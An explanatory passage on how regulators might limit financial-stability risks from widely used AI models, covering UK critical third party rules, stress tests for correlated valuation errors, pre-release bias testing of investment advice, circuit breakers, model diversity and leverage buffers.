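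Britain has stronger powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Parliament created these powers in 2023, and regulators published the rules in November 2024. The rules apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. In April 2026 it had not yet designated any but expected to make its first decisions within the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The powers are mainly meant to keep services running, so a model that never fails but overvalues the same shares for all its users could satisfy the rules.

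Stress tests could look for that problem. A regulator would ask banks and funds what they would do if all their models overvalued the same assets by, say, 20%, then tell them how the others had responded and ask again. The Bank of England has already run an exercise with several rounds of this kind, but without the AI error. Choosing the error and its correlation is difficult because nobody has measured either for the models that firms use, and designers who choose them freely can get almost any result. The Bank of England has mentioned system-wide exercises on AI as a future possibility but hasn't made them a requirement.

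Developers could also test a model's investment advice for bias before release by asking the old and new versions the same questions about thousands of companies and checking whether the favourites had changed. This would catch an accidental reversal before it reached millions of people. It wouldn't show which version valued the shares correctly, and an app's own instructions can change the advice afterwards. But publishing the results should help arbitrageurs act against the bias together.

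Existing rules only partly cover such testing. Since 2023, British banks have had principles for managing model risk, and the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says these deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The principles apply to banks, so they don't require the developer of a public chatbot to test anything. An FCA report in July 2026 called for a review of whether the rules cover the use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to 金融界's *英央行发布半年度评估！AI暗藏金融稳定多重风险* (2026), an AI-written news summary in Chinese. The European Union's AI Act lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not investment advice.

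US exchanges already halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, except late in the session. At 20%, they close for the day. A halt gives people time to check a false report and buyers time to raise money, but fear of one can also lead investors to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after they were triggered on two days in the first week. Market-wide halts wouldn't have helped in August 2007, because the overall market rose on the first two days of the losses. Breeden has suggested exploring limits or kill switches for faulty AI models, but no such rule exists yet, and exchanges would need some way to tell which orders came from AI.

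The last proposal is to encourage investors to use a wider range of models, so that more of their errors cancel out. If everyone who uses one model switched to an even mix of four equally accurate ones with an error correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average estimate would fall by only 21%, and adding more models of this kind could never reduce it by more than 29%. Models built in different ways might do better, and Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found in *Ex Machina* that the type of AI greatly affects financial stability. But a regulator that required variety could push some investors towards worse advice. Mandatory diversity remains a proposal by researchers such as Brunnermeier.

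All five measures deal with AI, while the damage from forced selling depends mostly on debt. In autumn 2022, for example, British pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds had to sell as prices fell, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy. Regulators now require the funds that manage these investments to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive very severe losses. This buffer works whatever triggers the selling, including AI. It lowers returns in good years, and the requirement can't easily be extended to every hedge fund, since many are based abroad. But the Bank of England reported that these pension strategies remained resilient when bond yields jumped in March 2026.
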